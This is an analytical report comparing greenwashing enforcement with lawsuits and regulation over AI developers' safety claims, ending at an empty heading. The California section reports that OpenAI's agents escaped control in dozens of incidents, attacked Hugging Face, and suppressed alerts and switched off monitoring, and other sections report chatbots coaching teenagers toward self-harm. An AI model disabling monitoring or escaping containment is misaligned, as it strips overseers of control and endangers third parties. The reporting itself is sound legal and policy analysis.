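Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court ruling before it could punish a company for breaking consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide cases itself and fine companies up to £300,000 or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *UK Competition And Market Authority Provides New Green Marketing Guidance*, the CMA has also explained that a shop may be liable for repeating a manufacturer's misleading green claim merely by offering the product for sale.

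By October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new regime and settled seven, and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). The settled cases concerned pricing practices. One homeware supplier, for example, paid £4.8 million for false time-limited offers (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026, *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million*). The CMA doesn't seem to have fined anyone for greenwashing under these powers yet. Britain's advertising watchdog acts more often on green claims but can't impose fines. In June 2026 it banned advertisements by Adidas, Calvin Klein and Uniqlo (Armstrong, 2026, *Adidas, Calvin Klein and Uniqlo ads banned over greenwashing*).

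Canada went furthest in making companies prove their claims. Since June 2024, a company that advertises a product's environmental benefits has had to test them adequately first. If the Competition Bureau, the national regulator, proves that a company made such a claim, the company must produce the tests. MLT Aikins' *Competition Bureau Provides Clarity On Compliance With The Competition Act’s “anti-greenwashing” Provisions* (2026) notes that courts have refused to count customers' experience, technical manuals or studies of similar products as tests.

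The 2024 law also required claims about a whole business to be based on an "internationally recognized methodology". Companies complained that the phrase was undefined. From June 2025, campaign groups and competitors could ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases. The government concluded that the rules were discouraging investment and causing some companies to slow their environmental work.

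Parliament removed the methodology requirement in March 2026. It also stopped private parties from challenging claims about a business as unsubstantiated. Companies still need adequate evidence, but under guidelines from October 2026 they may use their own methods. Gowling WLG's *The Grass Is Greener… But Is The Guidance Clearer?* (2026) points out that the regulator gives no definitive test for whether such a method is rigorous enough.

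Parliament did not change the rules on products. A laboratory can test whether a bottle breaks down in compost, but no equivalent test shows whether an oil company is good for the climate. Even an honest company can struggle to obey a law that requires a recognized method before anyone agrees on one.

### Six decisions

These decisions concern five companies, because American and German authorities each penalized one of them, DWS. Several of the decisions are settlements or rest on admissions, so they are better evidence of what authorities can prove than of how courts resolve a hard dispute.

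| Company and date | Claim | Contrary evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, United States, September 2023 | It followed specific policies for considering ESG factors when it invested | It had not adequately carried out parts of its own policy | $19 million |
| KLM, Netherlands, March 2024 | Customers could help create a "more sustainable future" through tree planting and alternative fuels | These measures reduced the harm from flying only marginally | 15 of 19 statements misleading, no fine |
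| Mercer, Australia, August 2024 | Its "Sustainable Plus" pension options excluded companies involved in gambling, alcohol and carbon-intensive fossil fuels | The options held shares in dozens of such companies | A$11.3 million |
| Vanguard, Australia, September 2024 | It screened the bonds in an "ethically conscious" fund against ethical criteria | About 74 percent of the fund, by value, had not gone through the screening | A$12.9 million |
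| DWS, Germany, April 2025 | It was a "leader" in ESG, which was part of its "DNA" | Its practice did not match its publicity | €25 million |
| TotalEnergies, France, October 2025 | It aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 and was a major player in the energy transition | It was still expanding oil and gas production | Order to remove the claims or pay €10,000 a day, plus €8,000 for each of three campaign groups |

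The Australian regulator had the simplest task. Mercer had named the industries it excluded, so anyone with a list of its investments could check for casinos or breweries without having to decide what "sustainable" means. Vanguard had reported its own error, which the court could confirm by comparing the promised screening with the actual screening.

Active Super, another Australian pension fund, contested a similar case. It argued that some of its investments in excluded industries didn't count because it held them indirectly, through pooled funds. The court thought an ordinary reader wouldn't draw that distinction, and in March 2025 it imposed a penalty of A$10.5 million. The net impression of a claim therefore matters even when its wording is exact, because a company can't defend a misleading claim with a definition that customers have never heard.

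The violation in the DWS cases was policy-practice decoupling, a gap between the company's ESG policy and what its staff did. Clients could read the policy but couldn't see whether staff followed it, whereas the whistleblower, DWS's former head of sustainability, could. DWS settled the American case without admitting or denying the findings.

In the KLM and TotalEnergies cases, the courts had to judge broader impressions. The companies' main activities were public, so the courts didn't need secret documents, but they did need a view of what those activities meant for the climate. Calling carbon neutrality an "ambition" didn't protect TotalEnergies in Paris, where the court found that the company hadn't made clear to consumers that it was relying on its own scenario for the energy transition. But the court rejected the campaigners' complaints about statements on natural gas and biofuels because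 it didn't regard those statements as consumer advertising.

Every fine in the table followed a contradiction between what a company said and what it did. The broader cases ended in declarations and orders, partly because of who brought them. Regulators and prosecutors can seek fines, but campaign groups brought the Dutch and French cases in civil courts.

### Whether penalties change behaviour

Most of these sums are small for the companies that paid them. If TotalEnergies ignored the French order for a year, it would owe €3.65 million, which is less than three hours of its 2024 profit of $15.8 billion. Public embarrassment and the risk of further litigation probably give it stronger reasons to obey.

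Even a fine larger than the profit from a misleading claim may not deter a firm that has a good chance of escaping it. Suppose a false claim attracts an extra A$1 billion to a fund that charges 0.3 percent a year. The manager earns A$9 million in fees over three years. A fine the size of Vanguard's, A$12.9 million, would make the claim unprofitable if the manager were certain to be caught. With an even chance of being caught, the expected fine is A$6.45 million, which is less than the fees. The example leaves out legal costs and lost clients, which would strengthen the deterrent.

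The CMA's maximum fine is large enough to matter to almost any company. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined £1 billion, while DWS's German fine was €25 million. The FTC has less power because it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company already knew that the FTC had ruled against the practice. In 2010 the FTC warned Walmart, Kohl's and dozens of other retailers about selling rayon as bamboo. In 2022 it accused Walmart and Kohl's of doing it again, and Walmart agreed to pay $3 million and Kohl's $2.5 million.

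Some companies have changed their claims after investigations or new rules. DWS reported €459 billion of "ESG integrated" assets for 2020. After the investigations became public, it adopted a stricter definition and reported €115 billion of ESG assets for 2021. Lufthansa renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare", and Legal 500 quotes the airline as saying the change reflected new regulatory requirements. The new name is less misleading mainly because it is vaguer. In Canada, an alliance of oil sands producers removed everything from its website on the day the 2024 law took effect, one of several cases of companies saying less.

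Companies that kept publishing environmental claims don't seem to have fully adjusted to the Canadian law. More than a year after it took effect, the accountancy firm KPMG still found one or two potential misrepresentations per page of sustainability disclosures, according to Castanet's *Greenwashing rules to be scaled back, but scope of change remains unclear*. Nearly a third of these involved overly broad language. However, a potential misrepresentation isn't a violation, and KPMG has a commercial interest in finding problems that companies might pay it to fix.

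The existing examples show that companies react to enforcement, but not that customers end up better informed. They also don't measure deterrence well. To measure it, researchers would need to compare claims before and after a penalty, both at the company that paid it and at similar companies elsewhere, and check whether the claims became more accurate or just disappeared.

### What could apply to AI now

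Some of these tests only require comparing a company's statements with its records. Others depend on a technical standard, which environmental regulators often have and AI regulators mostly lack.

| Legal question | What would settle it for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Did the company do what it said? | Records of which model outsiders tested, and when |
| Did it have any evidence when it made the claim? | Dated test results |
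| Did it leave out a fact that reverses the impression? | Internal reports of failed tests or incidents |
| Did an outside body approve the product? | That body's own records |
| Was the evidence good enough? | An accepted method of testing for the danger |
| Does the model deserve a general label such as "safe"? | An agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Is an improvement large enough to matter? | An agreed measure of safety |
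| Is a plan for future safeguards realistic? | Expert agreement on which safeguards would work |

Regulators could ask the first four questions today. If a developer announced that outside experts had tested a model before release, an investigator could compare the date of their report with the release date. The last four would lead to a dispute between experts. A developer could defend a weak test much as Allbirds defended its carbon footprint, by pointing out that it had described the method accurately.

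Regulators can already enforce substantiation rules against a developer that had no evidence for its claim, but they will struggle to enforce them against one whose evidence was poor. Europe's ban on generic environmental claims would be even harder to copy. A company can justify calling a product "green" with an official eco-label, but there is no equivalent label for AI models. A ban on calling a model "safe" without recognized excellent performance would therefore prohibit the word entirely, at least until there was an agreed standard for excellent performance.

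Consumer law can apply to AI without AI-specific rules. In a statement on the British launch of Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer protection law applies to AI products and that companies must not mislead people about them or omit key information. The European Union directive lists a product's risks and test results among the main characteristics about which a trader can mislead consumers. It also forbids traders from hiding that a software update will make a digital service work worse, which could matter to people whose chatbot changes suddenly.

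These laws have limited reach because they protect buyers. A false claim about safeguards against biological weapons might not be material to a business that only wanted a coding assistant. Statements in an essay or before a legislature may not count as advertising. Developers also hold many of the records that would expose a false claim, and only an insider or an authority with the power to demand documents can get them.

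Authorities can already check AI developers' consumer claims for contradictions, missing evidence and misleading omissions, as they do with environmental claims, but the tests of quality will have to wait for technical standards.

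## Legal action over AI safety claims

Between June and November 2026, ten American states sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told the public about safety. They relied on the same kind of consumer law that regulators use against greenwashing. The allegations are still untested, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

### Routes to court

Consumer protection law is the broadest basis for legal action over AI safety claims. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Legislators deliberately worded it broadly enough to cover new kinds of deception, according to *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is similar, and neither law requires proof of intent.

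California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. A large developer can therefore break the law by failing to follow its own framework, although it decides how much to commit to.

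SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, a defence that companies accused of greenwashing usually lack. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would therefore not normally violate SB 53, but it could violate consumer law.

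Investors have a separate route under securities law if a company misleads them.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must show | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Mainly the state, and customers who lost money | The claim was likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus repayment of gains |
| Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | The state and consumers | The claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, plus damages |
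| SB 53 | The attorney general | The developer misled people about catastrophic risk or broke its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The claim was false or misleading and mattered to investors. Some cases also require intent or recklessness | Investors' losses and fines |

*California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2025) gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million. Even at the lower of the revenue figures reported for late 2026, OpenAI takes in that much in less than eleven minutes.

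### Florida

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes OpenAI as saying that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is "core to our mission". The state says that OpenAI doesn't verify users' ages and that its parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. It cites researchers who posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write plans for drug use and self-injury. It also describes several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length.

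The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and fraud. Florida wants damages, penalties and an order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

"Safe by default" is the most promising statement for Florida's case. It means that children are protected even if their parents do nothing, and anyone can test it by opening a teenager's account. But many of the harms in the complaint involved GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. To show that the statement was misleading, Florida needs evidence about the version teenagers were using when OpenAI made the statement.

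Florida's case about testing is weaker so far. The state alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before a Google release, replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, that is a serious failing. Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through "adequate safety testing", but the complaint quotes no statement in which OpenAI said so. Much of the state's account comes from press interviews, some with unnamed employees. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", so it will need internal records or sworn testimony to prove them.

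Florida also objects that advertisements for ChatGPT don't mention that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can respond that it warns users of this in a notice below the chat box. A court would have to decide whether the notice corrects the impression left by an advertisement in which a family relies on ChatGPT to help run a 2,000-acre farm.

OpenAI first responded by moving the case to federal court, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

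An earlier ruling may help Florida's claims about defective design. In May 2025 another federal judge in the state refused to dismiss a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and rejected the argument that free speech protected its output, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2025). The ruling matters less for Florida's claims about deception, which mostly concern OpenAI's own advertising.

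### The federal investigation

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as some marketing materials, and plans to seek testimony from top executives.

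If that account is right, investigators, unlike outsiders, will be able to compare what a company told customers with what its engineers knew on the same day. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

In November 2024, the FTC settled with Evolv, which had advertised that its AI-powered scanners could detect weapons at school entrances. One of the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC could check Evolv's claims by testing whether a scanner detects a knife, but it has no equally simple way to check whether an AI developer can contain its models.

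### Eight states in October

Seven states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa was the eighth state in the group. The Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of breaking state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

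That accusation is worded much like Florida's complaint. The suits may therefore share much of their evidence, so eight suits shouldn't count as eight independent findings.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. A more recent test by the watchdog group Common Sense Media may help the states. The group reported in October that some of the teenage version's protections didn't work as intended. The test is better evidence about OpenAI's current claims than a conversation with GPT-4o, though it doesn't show that the failures hurt anyone.

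### California

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes. It was the first state suit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, although the October suits also mentioned rogue agents.

The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). This is a paraphrase, and the exact wording will matter because a claim of "constant" oversight is false if monitoring stopped for a day, while "strict" is a matter of opinion. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Associated Press' *California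 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", the most widely quoted figure in the case, and his office has described the others as cyber incidents too. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but even one serious lapse could contradict a claim of constant oversight.

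California makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a community. The nuisance claim could protect people who never bought anything from OpenAI, such as the staff and users of Hugging Face. But it doesn't depend on a misleading statement, so a win on nuisance alone would show that OpenAI had endangered the public without showing that it had engaged in safety-washing.

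The state is seeking a court order, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it counted a million people who had each seen one misleading statement, each would owe $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted individual communications such as brochures, which came to roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

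OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. This defense answers the nuisance claim better than the deception claim. If every developer has trouble containing its models, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it could still have overstated the quality of its oversight to the public. Similarly, high emissions from other companies' diesels would not have excused Volkswagen's advertising.

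California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when International Business Times UK reported on the case.

### Children's safety and containment

Outsiders can check a claim about child safety because they can use the product. Researchers can open an account, pretend to be 13 and record the answers, and families have the chat logs. Causation is harder to prove. A family may be able to show that a chatbot encouraged a suicide without being able to prove that their son would otherwise have lived. A state that sues only over a misleading statement can avoid much of that difficulty, since it doesn't have to prove that the statement caused a death.

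Claims about containment concern tests that outsiders never see. Causation is easier to establish here, because nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew when it made each statement, and the company holds most of the records. Its leaders missed the significance of early signs of trouble. Their ignorance would not excuse a false assurance under consumer law, but it might support a good-faith defence under SB 53.

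If Florida proved that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, that would not be evidence that OpenAI had lied about containment, and a company with excellent containment can still lose a child-safety suit.

### A watchdog's complaint under SB 53

In the first prominent accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

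OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Both sides have a point. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the model's system card, but it also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. A promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company may resolve an ambiguity in its own favour and then rely on its own uncertain test. The escapes that summer involved other models, so they don't settle the question.

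Substantiation law treats ambiguity more strictly because it requires a company to have evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim. SB 53 has no such rule. Its good-faith exemption covers statements but not failure to comply with the company's framework, so a court would first have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's clarification was a material change, the company also had to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

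The complaint was partly successful as a test of what watchdogs can do. The Midas Project needed only public documents and got a specific answer from OpenAI. The group is a persistent critic of OpenAI, which subpoenaed it in 2025 during litigation with Elon Musk, but readers can check its argument against the framework without trusting it. Like any other outsider, it can't sue for penalties under SB 53. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and neither of the claims California brought in November was a separate SB 53 claim.

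The dispute also shows that SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The attorney general can enforce a commitment to add three specific safeguards before release, but would have difficulty proving that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

### Misleading investors

Securities law became more relevant to AI developers when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, although the rules against fraud also cover shares in private companies.

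The earliest American cases concerned AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 over exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data to make its investment predictions more accurate. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by presenting the app as automated when workers were completing purchases by hand. Like Mercer's list of excluded industries, these claims could be checked against records.

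A better precedent for safety claims comes from aviation. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the company said the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already identified a safety problem with its flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. Boeing's statement mattered to investors, even though it sounds like puffery, because they had just seen a plane crash and wanted to know whether another might.

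A warning can also mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as a future possibility. In 2024, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had warned of possible security failures without disclosing one it had already found. An AI developer could face a similar complaint if it warned investors that its models "could" escape containment after they had already done so.

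Investors who buy shares in a public offering have an extra advantage because they can recover money from the company for a material falsehood in the offering document without proving that it meant to mislead them. If Anthropic's document had contained such a falsehood about safety, which nobody has shown, an investor who bought at the offer price of $83 and sold at $70 could claim up to $13 a share. Anthropic could reduce or defeat the claim by proving that something else caused the fall, and there were plenty of other explanations in November.

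Some safety claims, such as those about safeguards against biological weapons, don't matter to buyers, so consumer law doesn't cover them, but securities law may. Shareholders have reason to care whether the safeguards work, because one disaster could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a ban on the product. But securities law would compensate them for the fall in their shares and do nothing for the victims of the disaster.

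### Three statements a court might consider

In September 2025 the chair of OpenAI's board, Bret Taylor, said that "safety is our highest priority", as quoted in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). A court would probably call this puffery, but read literally it ranks safety above everything else, and Florida has some evidence about OpenAI's actual priorities. Before he resigned in 2024, Jan Leike told the board that alignment and safety came third, after products and revenue (first) and capabilities research (second). Florida also alleges that a safety team promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power got 1 or 2 percent. Both examples are older than Taylor's statement, so they don't show that it was false when he made it. A state would do better to sue over the 20 percent promise, since accounting records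 could show whether OpenAI kept it, if the state could also show that customers cared about the promise.

A claim that a company tested a model before release is easier to litigate. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said that more than 70 outside experts had tested it. If those experts had tested a different version or never seen the model, records would show that the claim was false. If they had tested it in a rush, the claim would be literally true, so Florida would have to persuade a court that "tested" implied something more thorough. A word such as "extensive" in the company's claim would help, as would emails in which staff said they needed more time.

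Numerical safety claims are the easiest to check. OpenAI gave percentages when it claimed that GPT-5 was less deceptive than its predecessor, so the claim isn't puffery, and the company must have had the results when it published them. A regulator would have a good case if OpenAI's records contained different numbers, or if the company had run the test several times and reported only the best result. There is no public evidence of either. If the figures match the records, the remaining objection is that the test was a poor measure of deception, and a court would have to choose between experts.

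Greenwashing law carries over in part to AI safety claims, most clearly to those that a company's own records can contradict. How much further it extends may stay unclear for years, because companies often settle. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. If OpenAI also settles, ChatGPT may become safer for children, but developers still won't know how much evidence they need before they call a model safe.

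## Firms that say less after scrutiny

A company can reduce its risk of being sued over its claims by making fewer of them, as Canada's oil sands producers did when they emptied their website. Saying little to avoid scrutiny is called greenhushing. It can hide good work that investors and rivals could have learned from, but the public is better off if silence replaces a misleading claim. To tell which has happened, researchers need to know what the company does as well as what it says.

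### Counting what companies don't say

The best-known figures come from South Pole, a climate consultancy that also develops carbon offsets. In 2022 it surveyed 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets. Most had set science-based targets, but 23 percent said they didn't plan to publicize them, according to Carrier Management (2022). The survey report, quoted in Planet Tracker's *Greenhushing*, describes companies that would not publicize their progress beyond the bare minimum or what a target-setting body required. Some of these companies had therefore probably published a target without advertising it.

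South Pole's *Survey finds most companies going quiet on green goals* (2024) reports on a survey of 1,400 companies. Of those that found climate communication at least as difficult as before, 58 percent said they planned to communicate less, but nobody checked whether they did.

Counting words avoids that problem. In calls with investors about the fourth quarter of 2021, 155 S&P 500 companies mentioned "ESG". Two years later only 29 did, according to Ballotpedia's *ESG mentions on earnings calls hit lowest level in nearly five years* (2024). Some executives may have switched to another term, but Bloomberg Law's *Climate Talk on S&P 500 Earnings Calls Drops by Three-Quarters* (2025) reports that mentions of more than a dozen environmental terms fell by 76 percent in three years. Companies were clearly talking less about the environment on these calls, but they may also have been doing less,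 or investors may have stopped asking.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) compares action with disclosure at 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022. Disclosure rose with action up to a point, then fell among the most active companies. The paper explains this with a model in which publicity attracts scrutiny, which even a well-run company sometimes fails.

Suppose a well-run company passes scrutiny 80 percent of the time and a badly run one 40 percent. If investors think a company has a 30 percent chance of being well run, a pass raises that to 46 percent and a failure lowers it to 13 percent. If they start at 90 percent, a pass raises it only to 95 percent and a failure lowers it to 75 percent. On average, scrutiny raises investors' estimate for a well-run company by about 9 percentage points if they start at 30 percent, but by less than 1 point if they start at 90 percent. A company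 with an excellent reputation therefore has little reason to pay for publicity.

The pattern fits the model but doesn't show why companies say less. A very active company may have less left to announce. World Economic Forum (2022) quotes a similar explanation, that the first company to reach net zero gets press coverage but nobody cares about the 347th.

### What renamed funds reveal

Investment funds are easier to study because researchers can see what the funds own. In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidelines for funds with ESG terms in their names, and gave existing funds a year to comply. A fund with "sustainable" or "environmental" in its name should, among other things, exclude companies that earn more than a set share of revenue from fossil fuels, which for coal is 1 percent.

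ESMA (2025) examined 924 funds that had told shareholders how they would respond to the guidelines on fund names. About two-thirds changed their names, and 61 percent of those dropped every ESG term. Almost half of these replaced the terms with words such as "Screened" or "Committed", which may still sound green to an investor. Morningstar Sustainalytics estimated that only 19 percent of all the funds covered by the guidelines had changed their names by the deadline. ESMA's share is much higher because its sample left out funds that announced no change.

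Funds that held any of the excluded fossil-fuel companies were about 60 percent more likely to change their names than funds that held none. Name changes alone cut the fossil-fuel holdings of funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion. This made the names more accurate without moving any money out of fossil fuels.

Funds that kept their ESG terms cut their fossil-fuel holdings by more than 40 percent, while those that dropped the terms hardly cut theirs. ESMA, evaluating its own guidelines, regards this as a success, but acknowledges that investors were withdrawing money from the funds that kept the terms and that the fossil-fuel holdings seem to have begun falling before the final guidelines.

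### Why companies go quiet

Several causes can produce the same silence.

| Cause | What happens to the company's conduct | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of greenwashing suits | It stays the same | Companies go quiet when a strict law takes effect |
| Political attacks on ESG | It stays the same | Companies exposed to hostile politicians go quiet, and others don't |
| An abandoned goal | It gets worse | Investment or emissions move away from the goal |
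| Correction of a false claim | It stays the same or improves | The company never had support for the claim |
| Worry that customers link "green" with poor quality | It stays the same | Companies drop the claim from products but keep it in reports to investors |

In 2020, BP planned to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025. This went further than greenhushing, because the company changed its business plan as well as its publicity.

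The fund data help to separate the effect of politics from that of the new guidelines. Among funds with fossil-fuel holdings that the guidelines exclude, those with American managers were about 65 percent more likely to change their names than those with European managers. ESMA describes the difference among funds without such holdings as negligible, although its regression shows a small but statistically significant one. Hostility to ESG in the United States therefore seems to have mattered most when keeping the name would also have forced a manager to sell investments. But the location of a manager's head office is only a rough measure of political pressure.

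Other evidence on politics is weaker. *ESG Shifting Tides*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes both the decline in ESG language and the withdrawal of money from ESG funds to anti-ESG laws. The two declines happened together, but poor returns or stricter greenwashing rules could also have contributed to both. In South Pole's survey, French and Swedish companies admitted to greenhushing most often, which American politics can't easily explain.

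NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing an emerging trend or sign of less greenwashing* disputes that greenhushing is a trend. The institute's analysts found no sign of it in more than 70 corporate climate strategies, but they did find companies withdrawing claims they couldn't support. Danone, for example, stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and published a more specific target for methane from milk. These findings are good evidence that saying less is sometimes an improvement, but weaker evidence against greenhushing in general, because published strategies don't show what companies have kept to themselves.

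No study can yet show how much each of these causes contributed to the decline in green talk. Companies surveyed about their motives may give flattering answers, and word counts don't measure motives or conduct. The fund study measures conduct well, but its results may not apply to companies such as steelmakers.

### Whether compulsory reporting works

Governments can limit silence by making companies report. Since 2013 Britain has required listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Anyone could already look up the emissions of individual factories in a European register, but they had to work out which company owned each factory.

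Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, used that register to measure companies' emissions from 2009 to 2018. Independent verifiers had checked the figures both before and after the rule. The study compared 24 British companies with about 100 listed in other EU countries using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. If British emissions had fallen by 12 percent and the others by 4 percent, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 8 percentage points.

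The estimated cut in emissions was about 8 percent, with no significant change in gross profit margins. More than two-thirds of the British companies had already reported emissions voluntarily to an international project, so compulsory reporting seems to have had an effect beyond that of voluntary reporting. The factory figures were already public, so the likely reason is that a total in an annual report is much harder to ignore.

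All the affected companies were British, so anything else that happened only to British industry around 2013 could distort the result. Downar and colleagues excluded power producers because Britain had introduced an extra carbon charge on them that year. But they couldn't measure emissions outside Europe, and they counted only what companies emitted directly, so a factory that closed its own generator and bought electricity instead would appear cleaner. The study supports compulsory reporting where there is a common unit of measurement and a verified register, which AI safety lacks.

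### The pledge to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

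Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

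Anthropic could handle the ambiguity without dropping the pledge. It had already done so by applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The third reason matters more, because a pledge to pause only restrains a company that can't provide the promised safeguards, and Anthropic dropped the pledge when it began to expect that it might be in that position.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. "Greenhushing" is a poor description of the change because the company promises less about what it will do but publishes more about the dangers.

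### Other withdrawn commitments

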